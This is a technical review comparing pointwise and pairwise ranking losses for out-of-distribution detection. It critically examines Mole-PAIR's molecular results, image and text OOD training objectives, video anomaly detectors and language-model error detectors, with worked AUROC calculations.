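Both losses decrease as g²/V increases, so the same scorer minimizes both. This is also true on a finite training set when g and V are computed from the training scores. The losses may still behave differently during training, because gradient descent can take different paths and may not reach the best scorer.

For the exponential loss, even the class weights make no difference. The pointwise version is e^(−s(x)) for an OOD input and e^(s(z)) for an ID input. Let A be the weighted sum over OOD inputs and B the weighted sum over ID inputs. Adding a constant b to every score changes the total to Ae^(−b) + Be^b, and the best b reduces this to 2√(AB). Apart from the weights, AB is the product of Σe^(−s(x)) and Σe^(s(z)), which is the pairwise exponential loss. The pointwise and pairwise losses therefore have the same best scorer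 for any class proportion. Kotłowski and colleagues use this calculation to show that the weights don't matter. It also helps explain why AdaBoost, which minimises the pointwise version, came close to RankBoost in Cortes and Mohri's experiments.

In the Gaussian example, pointwise exponential loss gives equal weights and an AUROC of 0.814 without class balancing. Pointwise training alone therefore does not cause the problem that least squares had with uneven classes.

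Kotłowski and colleagues conjecture that class weights have little effect on the logistic loss too, but the Gaussian example is an exception. With balanced classes, the example is symmetric and logistic regression gives both features equal weight. When OOD inputs become very rare, the model's score z is strongly negative on nearly all inputs, so σ(z) is close to e^z. At the minimum of the loss, the mean of the ID inputs weighted by e^z must then match the mean of the OOD inputs. Weighting a Gaussian this way shifts its mean by Σ_ID w, so w approaches Σ_ID⁻¹δ = (2, 2/9). The first weight is nine times the second, and AUROC falls to 0.758. Developers who train a linear layer on fixed features with cross-entropy therefore have a reason to balance the classes, even though balancing would not change the ideal ranking of a fully flexible model.

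### Finite data

Two losses with the same ideal solution can still produce different detectors when training data is limited. Agarwal left open the question of when the pointwise or pairwise version of a loss converges faster, so the evidence here comes mainly from experiments.

Kotłowski and colleagues trained linear scorers with pointwise logistic loss, pointwise exponential loss and pairwise hinge loss. Their artificial data had 50 features and enough label noise that the best possible AUROC was 0.9. They generated the labels with linear and nonlinear rules and put either 50% or 90% of inputs in the positive class. Each training set had 1,000 examples. The pairwise hinge loss did slightly better than the logistic loss on balanced data and slightly worse on uneven data. The methods differed by at most about 0.01.

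Kotłowski and colleagues compared losses on 11 real datasets, none about OOD detection, and saw no consistent advantage for any method. The pairwise hinge had the highest AUROC on seven datasets, the logistic loss on three and the exponential loss on one. Most gaps were small, but on Haberman, a dataset about the survival of breast cancer patients, the pairwise hinge reached 0.685 and the logistic loss 0.618. This comparison can't isolate the effect of pairing, because the losses also differ in shape. The exponential loss, whose pairwise version has the same best scorer, reached only 0.632 on that dataset.

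Menon and Williamson's experiments keep the shape of the loss the same. They trained regularised linear models on four small public datasets and averaged the results over five random splits. They chose the training settings by average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but also reported AUROC:

| Dataset | Logistic, pointwise | Logistic, pairwise | Exponential, pointwise | Exponential, pairwise |
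|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.911 | 0.916 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Housing | 0.760 | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.731 |
| German | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| Car | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The only sizeable gaps are on the housing data, where the pointwise losses did better. But the standard deviations there ranged from 0.04 to 0.11. The gap was also almost as large for the exponential loss, although in theory the best pointwise and pairwise scorers don't differ for that loss if the model has a free constant. Regularisation, tuning and the choice of splits probably explain much of the gap.

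Neither balancing nor pairing makes up for a shortage of OOD inputs. With 10 OOD and 990 ID inputs, balancing gives each OOD input 99 times the weight of an ID input. Pairing has a similar effect, since each OOD input appears in 990 pairs and each ID input in 10. In both cases, a single mislabelled or unusual OOD input can strongly influence the detector.

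## Molecular detectors trained on pairs

None of those small datasets involved OOD detection. He and colleagues test pairwise training on a real detection problem from drug discovery. A network that predicts whether a molecule is biologically active can be confidently wrong about a molecule unlike its training data, and a laboratory that relies on the prediction may waste money making and testing the compound. Their detector, Mole-PAIR (Molecular Preference-Aligned Instance Ranking), learns from pairs of ID and OOD molecules. It usually beats the detectors they compare it with by a wide margin, but those detectors were trained without OOD molecules, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the pairwise loss.

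### A scoring head trained on preferences

Mole-PAIR builds on a molecular foundation model, a network that other researchers trained on a large collection of molecules. In their experiments, He and colleagues test it with MiniMol, which reads a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and with Uni-Mol, which uses an estimate of the atoms' positions in space. Each model turns a molecule into 512 numbers. Mole-PAIR leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a small network on top, called a head, which turns the 512 numbers into a single score. The head has layers of 256, 128 and 1 units, with about 164,000 adjustable numbers.

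The training data consist of molecules labelled as ID or OOD, with no information about their chemical properties. Each batch contains equal numbers of ID and OOD molecules. The loss is the logistic loss with β = 0.1, averaged over the pairs in the batch, plus the penalty on large scores.

He and colleagues adapt this loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Both methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the stronger of two items is more likely to win. In Mole-PAIR, an item's strength is the negative of its OOD score, and the ID molecule should always win. If its OOD score is 10 points lower than the OOD molecule's, then βd = 1 and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a 73% chance of winning.

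Mole-PAIR's pairs are only partly analogous to human preferences. When someone compares two responses, their choice can reveal something about that particular pair. In Mole-PAIR, every ID molecule is preferred to every OOD molecule, so 2,000 molecules of each kind produce four million preferences that all follow from 4,000 labels. A pointwise loss could use the same information.

### What makes a molecule OOD

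Half of the datasets come from Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DrugOOD*, who built them from ChEMBL, a public database of small molecules and their measured biological activity. They wanted to test whether activity predictors still work on unfamiliar molecules, so they tried to make the difference between training and test molecules as large as possible. They first sort the molecules into groups, then put the groups in order and cut the resulting list. About 60% of the molecules end up on the ID side. There are three versions:

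| Split | Molecules in a group share | Order of the groups | ID side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | the number of atoms | number of atoms | largest molecules |
| Scaffold | the core structure | molecular size | largest scaffolds |
| Assay | the experiment that tested them | number of molecules tested | largest experiments |

In the size split, every ID molecule has more atoms than every OOD molecule, so a detector could reach an AUROC of 1 just by counting atoms. Size is a less reliable clue in the scaffold split, because a molecule with a small core can have large side groups.

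The assay split, by contrast, depends on how many other molecules were in the same experiment. That number is not a property of the molecule itself, so very similar molecules can end up on opposite sides of the split. Ji and colleagues note that large assays often come from automated screening of many compounds, which may leave a pattern that a detector can find. Even so, the best possible AUROC could be well below 1.

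The other datasets come from GOOD, a benchmark for graph neural networks. They cover whether molecules stop HIV from replicating (HIV), the results of 128 laboratory tests (PCBA) and solubility (ZINC). Each has a size split and a scaffold split. For every GOOD split, He and colleagues train on 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD molecules and test on 2,000 of each. For DrugOOD, they train on 2,000 of each and test on 1,000 of each.

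It is unclear which version of DrugOOD they used. Their text names the "general" version, which includes assays with as few as 10 molecules, but their table of datasets lists the stricter "core" version, which requires at least 50. The choice of version could matter most for the assay splits, where the OOD molecules come from the smallest assays.

### Results

The baselines are six post-hoc detectors. He and colleagues train a small classifier on the same 512 numbers to predict the molecules' properties, then compute each detector's OOD score from the classifier's outputs or internal features. Three of the scores measure the classifier's confidence: maximum softmax probability, energy, and ODIN, a variant of the softmax score that slightly alters the input first. The other three are the Mahalanobis distance, the average distance to the 50 nearest training molecules (KNN), and the local outlier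 factor, which compares the density of points around the input with the density around its neighbours.

The table gives the AUROC of Mole-PAIR and the best baseline in each setting. IC50 and EC50 are two measures of a compound's potency.

| Dataset and split | MiniMol, best baseline | MiniMol, Mole-PAIR | Uni-Mol, best baseline | Uni-Mol, Mole-PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC50, size | 0.855 ± 0.047 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.855 ± 0.048 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
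| IC50, size | 0.765 ± 0.064 | 0.999 ± 0.000 | 0.759 ± 0.081 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| HIV, size | 0.921 ± 0.055 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.860 ± 0.038 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| PCBA, size | 0.735 ± 0.091 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.690 ± 0.090 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| ZINC, size | 0.688 ± 0.118 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.686 ± 0.081 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| EC50, scaffold | 0.685 ± 0.104 | 0.970 ± 0.000 | 0.748 ± 0.033 | 0.965 ± 0.001 |
| IC50, scaffold | 0.655 ± 0.051 | 0.983 ± 0.000 | 0.717 ± 0.053 | 0.977 ± 0.001 |
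| HIV, scaffold | 0.562 ± 0.066 | 0.777 ± 0.003 | 0.594 ± 0.015 | 0.728 ± 0.004 |
| PCBA, scaffold | 0.642 ± 0.034 | 0.924 ± 0.002 | 0.568 ± 0.054 | 0.875 ± 0.001 |
| ZINC, scaffold | 0.638 ± 0.011 | 0.614 ± 0.004 | 0.645 ± 0.093 | 0.549 ± 0.004 |
| EC50, assay | 0.572 ± 0.008 | 0.711 ± 0.002 | 0.599 ± 0.022 | 0.650 ± 0.004 |
| IC50, assay | 0.614 ± 0.007 | 0.660 ± 0.003 | 0.575 ± 0.010 | 0.640 ± 0.003 |

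Mole-PAIR does better in 22 of the 24 comparisons. With MiniMol, its AUROC is on average 0.19 higher than the best baseline's. The 28.3% average gain that He and colleagues report is relative to the baseline's AUROC, so they count the rise from 0.685 to 0.970 as 41.6%.

The Mole-PAIR paper doesn't explain what its ± figures measure. Each dataset has one fixed split, so the figures probably show how much results vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary if the models were tested on different molecules. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.66 on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD molecules has a standard error of about 0.012. The gain of 0.046 on the IC50 assay split is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Mole-PAIR's deficit of 0.024 on the ZINC scaffold split with MiniMol is less certain, because each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.009. With Uni-Mol the deficit is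 larger, but the baseline's results vary by about as much as the deficit.

In use, a detector needs a threshold, and FPR95 is the share of OOD molecules it accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID molecules. On the EC50 scaffold split with MiniMol, FPR95 is 17.8% for Mole-PAIR and 71.6% for the best baseline. On the assay splits, Mole-PAIR's FPR95 is still between 82% and 89%, depending on the dataset and foundation model. He and colleagues write that Mole-PAIR lowers FPR95 to below 20% on assay splits, but this contradicts their own table.

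### Training on OOD molecules is an advantage in itself

Unlike the baselines, Mole-PAIR both uses a pairwise loss and trains on molecules from the same OOD distribution as the test molecules. The baselines use a classifier trained to predict chemical properties, with no OOD molecules in its training data.

Even a few labelled OOD molecules can make a detector much better. On the HIV size split with MiniMol, the energy score has an AUROC of 0.167, so it ranks most pairs the wrong way round. Changing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.833, but someone would need at least a few labelled OOD molecules to know to do this. The near-perfect results on the DrugOOD size splits are also weak evidence for pairwise training, because labelled examples make it easy to learn that small molecules are OOD with any loss.

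Training on OOD examples doesn't always produce a better detector. On the ZINC scaffold split, the Mahalanobis and KNN scores, which use only ID data, beat Mole-PAIR with both foundation models. Mole-PAIR's head may have learned differences between the training molecules that did not hold for the test molecules, but the published results don't include its training AUROC, which would help to check this.

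He and colleagues also leave out detectors designed specifically for molecules, such as the one in *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs* by Shen, Wang and colleagues, which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct molecules. They say they aim to improve existing foundation models, not to beat the best specialised detectors, which is reasonable. The more important omission from their results tables is a detector with the same head, trained on the same labelled molecules with cross-entropy or squared error.

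### Hinge against pointwise losses

The only direct comparison of losses is a figure that He and colleagues use to support their criticism of pointwise losses. It plots scores on the IC50 scaffold split. They report that the pairwise hinge loss separated ID from OOD molecules, while two pointwise losses left them overlapping.

A plot of scores can exaggerate the overlap. Detector A's scores all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so a histogram with bars 0.2 wide would put all eight inputs in the same bar, even though its AUROC is 1. An extreme score like detector C's 100 can have the same effect by stretching the axis.

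AUROC can also be high when the overlap is real. Suppose half the molecules in each class fall in a shared range, where both classes have the same score distribution, and the other half lie on the correct side of that range. A quarter of pairs have both molecules in the shared range, and half of those pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.875. In Uematsu and Lee's hinge example, the two bell curves share 32% of their area, and the best AUROC is 0.921. The pointwise detectors in the figure could therefore be somewhat or much worse than the hinge detector.

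If the pointwise losses do much worse, the loss alone is unlikely to be the reason. He and colleagues prove that their own loss leads to the best ranking given enough data and a flexible enough model, but cross-entropy has the same guarantee. The hinge detector's scores also suggest that the pointwise losses could have done better. If those scores separate the training molecules as clearly as the figure suggests, rescaling them and adding a constant would give a low cross-entropy. The head can make both changes in its last layer, so a network trained with a pointwise loss could also have produced well-separated scores, and these would have given a lower loss than overlapping ones.

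Pointwise training may have failed to find such a network because of a poor learning rate, too little training or a badly scaled output. The paper gives training settings for Mole-PAIR and for the property classifiers, but not for the two pointwise detectors. There appears to be no later version or published code with a numerical comparison. A fair test would train the same head on the same molecules with each loss, tune the learning rate separately for each loss, and report AUROC over several random splits. Including the number of atoms as a baseline would show how much of the task is recognising small molecules.

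### How much the loss focuses on misordered pairs

He and colleagues also argue that their loss concentrates training on difficult pairs, because a pair no longer takes up training effort once it is clearly in the right order. They tracked the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on the three EC50 splits. The shares of misordered and nearly tied pairs fell quickly at first, while the average score difference kept growing. The size split improved fastest, and the share of misordered pairs levelled off higher on the assay split than on the other two.

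Their measurements show that the gradient weights focus much less on misordered pairs than this description suggests. On average, misordered pairs got 14.7% more weight than correctly ordered pairs on the assay split, 28.4% more on the scaffold split and 32.4% more on the size split. When AUROC is 0.97, only 3% of pairs are misordered, so even with 28% more weight each, they contribute only about 4% of the total weight.

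Because β is small, even a pair with d = 10 has more than half the weight of a tied pair. With weights this similar, a training step mostly raises the average OOD score and lowers the average ID score. Moving the class averages apart could by itself produce the rapid early fall in misordered pairs, so the fall does not show that the loss targeted those pairs.

The loss at β = 0.1 is also close to the pairwise squared loss. When βd is small,

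log(1 + e^(−βd)) ≈ log 2 − βd/2 + (βd)²/8.

Completing the square turns the right-hand side into

(β²/8) × (2/β − d)² + a constant.

Apart from the constant factor and the added constant, this is the squared loss with a margin of 2/β, or 20. At d = 5, the approximation is off by about 0.0003. Balanced pointwise squared error has the same best scorer as the pairwise squared loss if the model can rescale its scores and add a constant, as Mole-PAIR's head can. The penalty on score size doesn't change this result. So if most score differences stay as small as the measured weights suggest, pointwise squared error on the same balanced data should have almost the same best scorer as Mole-PAIR's loss. The two losses could still produce different detectors if training stops before reaching that scorer.

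### Larger values of β

A larger β can make the loss put much more weight on misordered pairs. At β = 5, a pair misordered by one point gets about 150 times the weight of a pair correctly ordered by one point. If this weighting helps, AUROC should rise with β, at least where the classes are hard to separate.

He et al. tried values of β from 0.01 to 10 on the EC50 splits, with the penalty coefficient λ fixed at 0.01. On the scaffold split, AUROC was highest at β = 5, at about 0.953. On the assay split, β = 0.5 worked best, and on the size split β made little difference. They conclude that complicated shifts such as new scaffolds benefit from a stronger preference signal.

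But changing β also changes the effect of the penalty. If β rises from 0.1 to 5, the network can make all its scores 50 times smaller without changing the pairwise loss, and the penalty then becomes 2,500 times smaller. The improvement could therefore come partly from a weaker penalty. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a separate test at β = 0.1 the scaffold detector did best with λ = 0.05, a stronger penalty than in the β experiment.

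The best result in the β experiment is also lower than the main results for the same split, which were 0.970 with MiniMol and 0.965 with Uni-Mol, both at β = 0.1. Some other difference between the experiments, possibly the value of λ, must have outweighed the gain from choosing the best β.

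## Comparisons on images, text and other anomaly detectors

The molecular experiments of He and colleagues don't show how much of Mole-PAIR's gain comes from its pairwise loss. Researchers in other fields have often compared ranking losses with pointwise ones, but most of these ranking losses don't rank OOD inputs against ID inputs.

### Ranking images by class

In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with four losses, using only ID images. They followed OpenOOD, a benchmark with fixed datasets and splits. It divides its test data into near-OOD images, which resemble the ID images, and far-OOD images, which differ more. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD data include CIFAR-100 and the far-OOD data include handwritten digits.

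Two of the four losses compare images with each other. The average-precision (AP) loss takes one class at a time and ranks a batch of images by their logits for that class. Suppose the images ranked for "dog", from highest logit to lowest, show a dog, a cat, a dog and a truck. The precision is 1 at the first dog and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83 and the loss is 0.17.

The triplet loss is a hinge on squared distances D between feature vectors,

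max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + 1),

where p is an image of the same class as a, and n is an image of another class. Cross-entropy and the prototype loss, which draws each image's features towards a learned centre for its class, complete the set. The table gives the average AUROC (%) over five training runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
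|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 | 90.98 | 80.94 | 80.46 | 83.54 | 91.16 |
| AP | 88.80 | 92.34 | 79.32 | 77.68 | 82.47 | 90.54 |
| Triplet | 88.85 | 92.25 | 76.95 | 80.50 | 74.44 | 84.70 |
| Prototype | 87.87 | 91.28 | 79.95 | 79.85 | 80.78 | 89.73 |

Genç and colleagues warn that each of their results depends on both the loss and the scoring rule. The triplet network, for example, uses the distance to the nearest training image, while the others use class probabilities. This matters less when comparing AP with cross-entropy, because both ended up with the same scoring rule on all three datasets, the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly. AP did better on CIFAR-10, by 0.6 and 1.4 points, and worse on the other two datasets, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Each gap is more than 2.5 times its standard error across runs, so random variation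 in training probably doesn't explain the pattern.

AP's results may be uneven because its ranking doesn't fully determine the OOD score. Adding a constant to every image's "dog" logit leaves the AP loss unchanged but changes the class probabilities and therefore the entropy. These constants can't have been far off, though, because AP's accuracy on ID images was within 0.2 points of cross-entropy's. The triplet network had a more basic problem, as it classified only 68% of ImageNet-200 images correctly, compared with 87% for cross-entropy. The study did not measure FPR95.

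### Ranking documents within a label

In *SELFOOD*, Mekala, Samavedhi and colleagues (2023) also train without OOD data, but on text. Their loss compares the probability of a label such as "sports" in two ID documents, a sports article x₁ and an article x₂ on another subject. The loss is u × σ(u), where u = p(sports | x₂) − p(sports | x₁), and it falls as the sports article's probability rises above the other's. They expect an OOD document, which belongs under no label, to get a low probability for every label, so they use the maximum softmax probability to detect it.

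They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of four datasets and used the other three as OOD data. The baseline is the same model trained with cross-entropy for the same number of steps. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the three OOD datasets.

| Model and ID data | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, SELFOOD | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, SELFOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
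| BERT, Yelp reviews | 54.9 | 92.4 | 79.8 | 26.9 |
| BERT, New York Times | 97.7 | 98.0 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| BERT, climate questions | 94.0 | 98.4 | 42.0 | 10.7 |
| BERT, general questions | 96.2 | 100.0 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 73.4 | 75.3 | 71.6 | 63.4 |
| RoBERTa, New York Times | 97.4 | 99.7 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| RoBERTa, climate questions | 88.8 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa, general questions | 97.1 | 100.0 | 10.1 | 0.0 |

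SELFOOD has the better FPR95 in every row and the better AUROC in all but one. The exception is RoBERTa trained on climate questions with Yelp reviews as OOD data, where FPR95 improved from 79.5% to 37.6% but AUROC fell from 86.5% to 72.3%. SELFOOD caught more of the reviews at the FPR95 threshold, but it ranked the ones it missed very badly. Given these figures, it must on average have ranked a missed review as more out-of-distribution than at most about 35% of the climate questions.

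The ranking itself probably does not explain SELFOOD's gains. In each pair, Mekala and colleagues update the network only through p(sports | x₂), the probability of the wrong label, and treat the other probability as a constant. When they used the full gradient of the ranking loss, as ordinary gradient descent does, BERT's AUROC fell from 97.8% to 49.2% for climate questions against news, and from 98.4% to 60.3% with the roles swapped. Pointwise training with cross-entropy had reached 93.2% and 96.9% on these tasks.

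SELFOOD also cut BERT's classification accuracy on New York Times topics from 97.4% to 0.3%. A model can rank documents correctly within each label and still misclassify them. Suppose a sports article gets 0.4 for sports and 0.6 for arts, while an arts article gets 0.3 for sports and 0.7 for arts. Each label's probability is higher for the correct article, but the classifier labels both as arts. This doesn't explain why accuracy fell far below chance for 26 topics. The network may have given most articles the same rare label, because the one-sided update lowers the probabilities of rare labels less often.

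Mekala and colleagues say that their loss becomes zero once the ranking is right, which stops the classifier from becoming overconfident. By their formula, however, the loss is zero when the two probabilities are equal. It keeps falling as the correctly ranked probabilities move apart, reaching −0.27 when they are 0 and 1, so training continues to separate them, though less strongly.

The choice of score mattered about as much as the choice of loss. For BERT with Yelp reviews as ID data and news as OOD data, switching from cross-entropy to SELFOOD raised AUROC from 63.4% to 79.4%. Replacing the softmax score with the Mahalanobis distance on the SELFOOD network raised it to 97.4%. Mekala and colleagues do not report the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on the cross-entropy network.

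### Ranking classes within one image

Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, in *RankOOD*, a paper from the CVPR 2026 conference, use the order of the classes for a single image. For a photograph of a cat, a classifier might typically give "dog" the second-highest logit and "truck" a much lower one. They find the typical order for each class, then train a new network with cross-entropy plus a term that rewards this order. For three classes with logits f, the order cat, dog, truck has the probability

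exp(f_cat) / [exp(f_cat) + exp(f_dog) + exp(f_truck)] × exp(f_dog) / [exp(f_dog) + exp(f_truck)],

and the extra term is the negative logarithm of this probability. With logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, the probability is 0.71 × 0.88 = 0.62. Swapping the logits for dog and truck lowers it to 0.08. Cross-entropy is the same in both cases because it uses only the first factor.

This loss ranks classes, but for AUROC it is a pointwise loss because it sums over single images and never compares the scores of two inputs.

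The network trains without OOD images, but the final score is a weighted sum over the positions in the class order, and Denipitiyage and colleagues fit the weights on ID and OOD validation images. Averaged over the same three ID datasets that Genç and colleagues used, RankOOD reached a near-OOD AUROC of 85.4% and an FPR95 of 44.8%, compared with 83.9% and 52.6% for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. On far-OOD data, RankOOD had an AUROC of 89.7% and an FPR95 of 32.0%, compared with 86.2% and 42.0% for the maximum softmax probability.

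One test by Denipitiyage and colleagues separates the effect of the training from that of the score. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 24.2% on a cross-entropy network and 15.2% on the RankOOD network. Using the RankOOD score on the RankOOD network lowered it to 12.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the training, but the loss may not be the cause, because they trained their CIFAR networks for 500 epochs, whereas OpenOOD's default is 100.

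### Pointwise training with outliers

Outlier Exposure, the pointwise method of Hendrycks and colleagues, is still hard to outperform when suitable outliers are available. Its loss is the classifier's cross-entropy plus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions on outliers and the uniform distribution.

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares Outlier Exposure (OE) with newer methods under the OpenOOD protocol. The table gives results, in percent, for OE and for the maximum softmax probability of a classifier trained without outliers.

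| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, OE | FPR95, no outliers | FPR95, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 94.8 | 48.2 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 96.0 | 31.7 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 88.3 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 81.4 | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3 | 84.5 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1 | 88.2 | 35.4 | 35.2 |

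The large near-OOD gains on CIFAR depend partly on the training outliers. These outliers and one of the two near-OOD test sets both come from Tiny ImageNet, although their classes don't overlap. Outlier Exposure also beats RankOOD on near-OOD data, with an average AUROC of 89.3% in Denipitiyage and colleagues' tables, but it trains on outliers that RankOOD lacks.

The strongest recent variants are pointwise too. *AOE* replaces the uniform targets with softened versions of the network's own predictions, so a school bus can stay closer to "truck" than to "cat". This raised far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 81.4% to 86.0%. OCL, which adds an extra class for outliers, reached 83.7% in the same comparison.

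The squared hinge that Liu and colleagues apply to energies is pointwise too. With a as their bound for ID energies and b as the higher one for OOD energies, it is

L = mean of max(0, E(z) − a)² over ID inputs + mean of max(0, b − E(x))² over OOD inputs.

A low value of L guarantees a good ranking. The amount by which a pair falls short of a margin of b − a is

(b − a) − (E(x) − E(z)) = (E(z) − a) + (b − E(x)),

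which is at most the sum of the two hinge terms before squaring. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, and a misordered pair falls short by at least b − a. Averaging over pairs gives

1 − AUROC ≤ 2L / (b − a)².

If the bounds are 10 apart, for example, an L of 1 guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.98.

It is less clear how this training compares with current methods, because the main tables of *AOE* and *RankOOD* include energy only as a post-hoc score, without the hinge training. Used this way, energy has a near-OOD AUROC of 87.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 88.0% of the maximum softmax probability.

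### Known classes against artificial unknowns

Few of these studies rank unfamiliar inputs against familiar ones directly, as He and colleagues do for molecular graphs. *OpenAUC* (2022) does so for open-set recognition, in which a system has to classify images from known classes and reject images from unknown ones. It adds a pairwise squared loss, (1 − d)², to the usual classification loss. The method has no real unknowns to train on, so it creates artificial ones by mixing the internal features of two images from different known classes. A pair counts towards the pairwise loss only if the network classifies the known image correctly.

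The test used photographs of bird species, with three increasingly difficult sets of unknown species. The baseline is a well-tuned cross-entropy classifier with the same image augmentation and label smoothing. The error rates are taken at a threshold with a true positive rate of 95%, and are related but not identical to FPR95.

| Unknown species | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, with pairwise loss | Error, cross-entropy | Error, with pairwise loss |
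|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.3 | 88.8 | 28.4 | 28.1 |
| Medium | 82.3 | 83.2 | 42.1 | 39.7 |
| Hard | 76.3 | 78.1 | 52.3 | 47.6 |

Both networks classified 86.2% of the known species correctly, so better classification doesn't explain the gains. But the cross-entropy baseline never saw the artificial unknowns. Training it to recognise them with a pointwise loss would have shown whether the pairwise loss contributed to the gains or the extra data alone produced them.

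Another experiment suggests that the pairwise loss alone adds little. On six other benchmarks, the researchers compared a loss that counts every pair with one that counts only pairs in which the network classifies the known image correctly. They used their own measure, the share of pairs in which the network classifies the known image correctly and gives the unknown one a higher score. The average was 89.8% for cross-entropy, 90.1% with every pair counted and 91.4% with only the correctly classified pairs. Most of the improvement thus depended on requiring correct classification, which is part of the researchers' measure but not of AUROC.

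### Surveillance videos

Video anomaly detectors use pairs for a different reason. Their training labels often show only whether a video contains an anomaly, not which segments contain it. A common solution is to apply a hinge loss to the difference in score between the highest-scoring segment x of an anomalous video and the highest-scoring segment z of a normal one. The loss in *MIST* (2021) also penalizes the average score in the anomalous video, because most of its segments are probably normal.

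This hinge covers far fewer comparisons than the AUROC used to judge the detector. AUROC compares every anomalous frame with every normal one, including normal frames in the same video. *Motion-Aware Feature for Improved Video Anomaly Detection* (2019) identifies two problems with the hinge: a video can contain several anomalies, and a network can easily end up predicting that most segments are normal.

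Pointwise losses can also deal with missing labels. *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024) describes one that applies cross-entropy between the highest segment score and the label of the whole video. *MIST* and *Long-Short Temporal Co-Teaching for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) train a detector with the ranking hinge, use it to guess labels for individual clips, and then switch to cross-entropy.

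In *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection via Center-guided Discriminative Learning*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2021) apply cross-entropy to each clip in the highest-scoring quarter of a video's clips. They prefer a pointwise loss because pairwise methods' performance depends partly on batch size, which computer memory limits. On ShanghaiTech, a dataset of 437 videos, their detector reached a frame-level AUROC of 91.2%. Sultani and colleagues' earlier detector, which used the ranking hinge, reached 86.3%. Both methods trained on normal and anomalous videos.

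The detectors also use different input features, so the 4.9-point gap is not evidence against the hinge. Wan, Fang and colleagues combine appearance and motion features. With appearance features alone, their AUROC was 85.4%, below the hinge detector's. Their loss also includes a term that keeps the scores within each normal video close together, and without it AUROC was 89.1%. Averaging the top clips' scores before applying cross-entropy, instead of treating each clip separately, lowered it further to 86.5%. Together, these two changes to a pointwise loss lowered AUROC by almost as much as the gap between the detectors. The study reports false alarms at a fixed threshold of 0.5, not FPR95.

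### Errors of language models

Detecting language-model errors is the same ranking problem, with incorrect answers in place of OOD inputs and correct answers in place of ID inputs. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors for hallucinations (false or unsupported output), uses AUROC as its main measure. *ICR Probe* (2025) uses a pointwise loss, cross-entropy, to train a small network on signals from a language model's internal layers. It halves the learning rate when the validation loss, rather than AUROC, stops improving, although its final evaluation uses AUROC.

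*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) proposes a ranking method for models that answer questions about images. It criticises cross-entropy for directly favouring neither good ranking nor good calibration. This is too strong a claim about the loss itself, since predictions that minimise expected cross-entropy are calibrated and rank as well as possible. It is more convincing as a description of training, during which a network can drift between good ranking and good calibration. To address this, the paper chooses among saved versions of a network using a weighted combination of AUROC and calibration error on validation data. Developers can do this with any loss, so AUROC can guide pointwise training without any pairs in the loss.

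*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) compares two rewards in a more tightly controlled experiment, using each to fine-tune the language model Qwen2.5-7B on the same 6,000 questions. Both rewards come from the risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate changes as the model answers a larger share of the questions, starting with those it is most certain about. One reward only penalises incorrect answers, while the other also rewards correct ones. Both are ranking objectives, so the experiment doesn't compare ranking with pointwise training.

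Its outcome measure, the difference in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers, is also a poor substitute for AUROC. The average OOD and ID scores are 0.55 apart for detector B and only 0.07 apart for detector A, but B has the lower AUROC.

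## Thresholds, probabilities and unfamiliar inputs not seen in training

A detector needs a threshold to flag inputs, but pairwise training doesn't determine one, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. If a second training run gave detector A the same scores plus 5, the threshold of 0.5 that had separated its ID and OOD inputs would flag them all. For the same reason, a score learned only from differences is not a probability, even if it lies between 0 and 1.

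### Setting the threshold

The usual way to set a threshold needs only ID inputs that were not used in training. Developers score these inputs, sort the scores and put the threshold just above the lowest 95%. This doesn't change the scores, so AUROC stays the same. But if a system outputs only its decisions, all flagged inputs are tied, and so are all accepted ones. Rounding detector B's scores had this effect and lowered its AUROC to 0.75.

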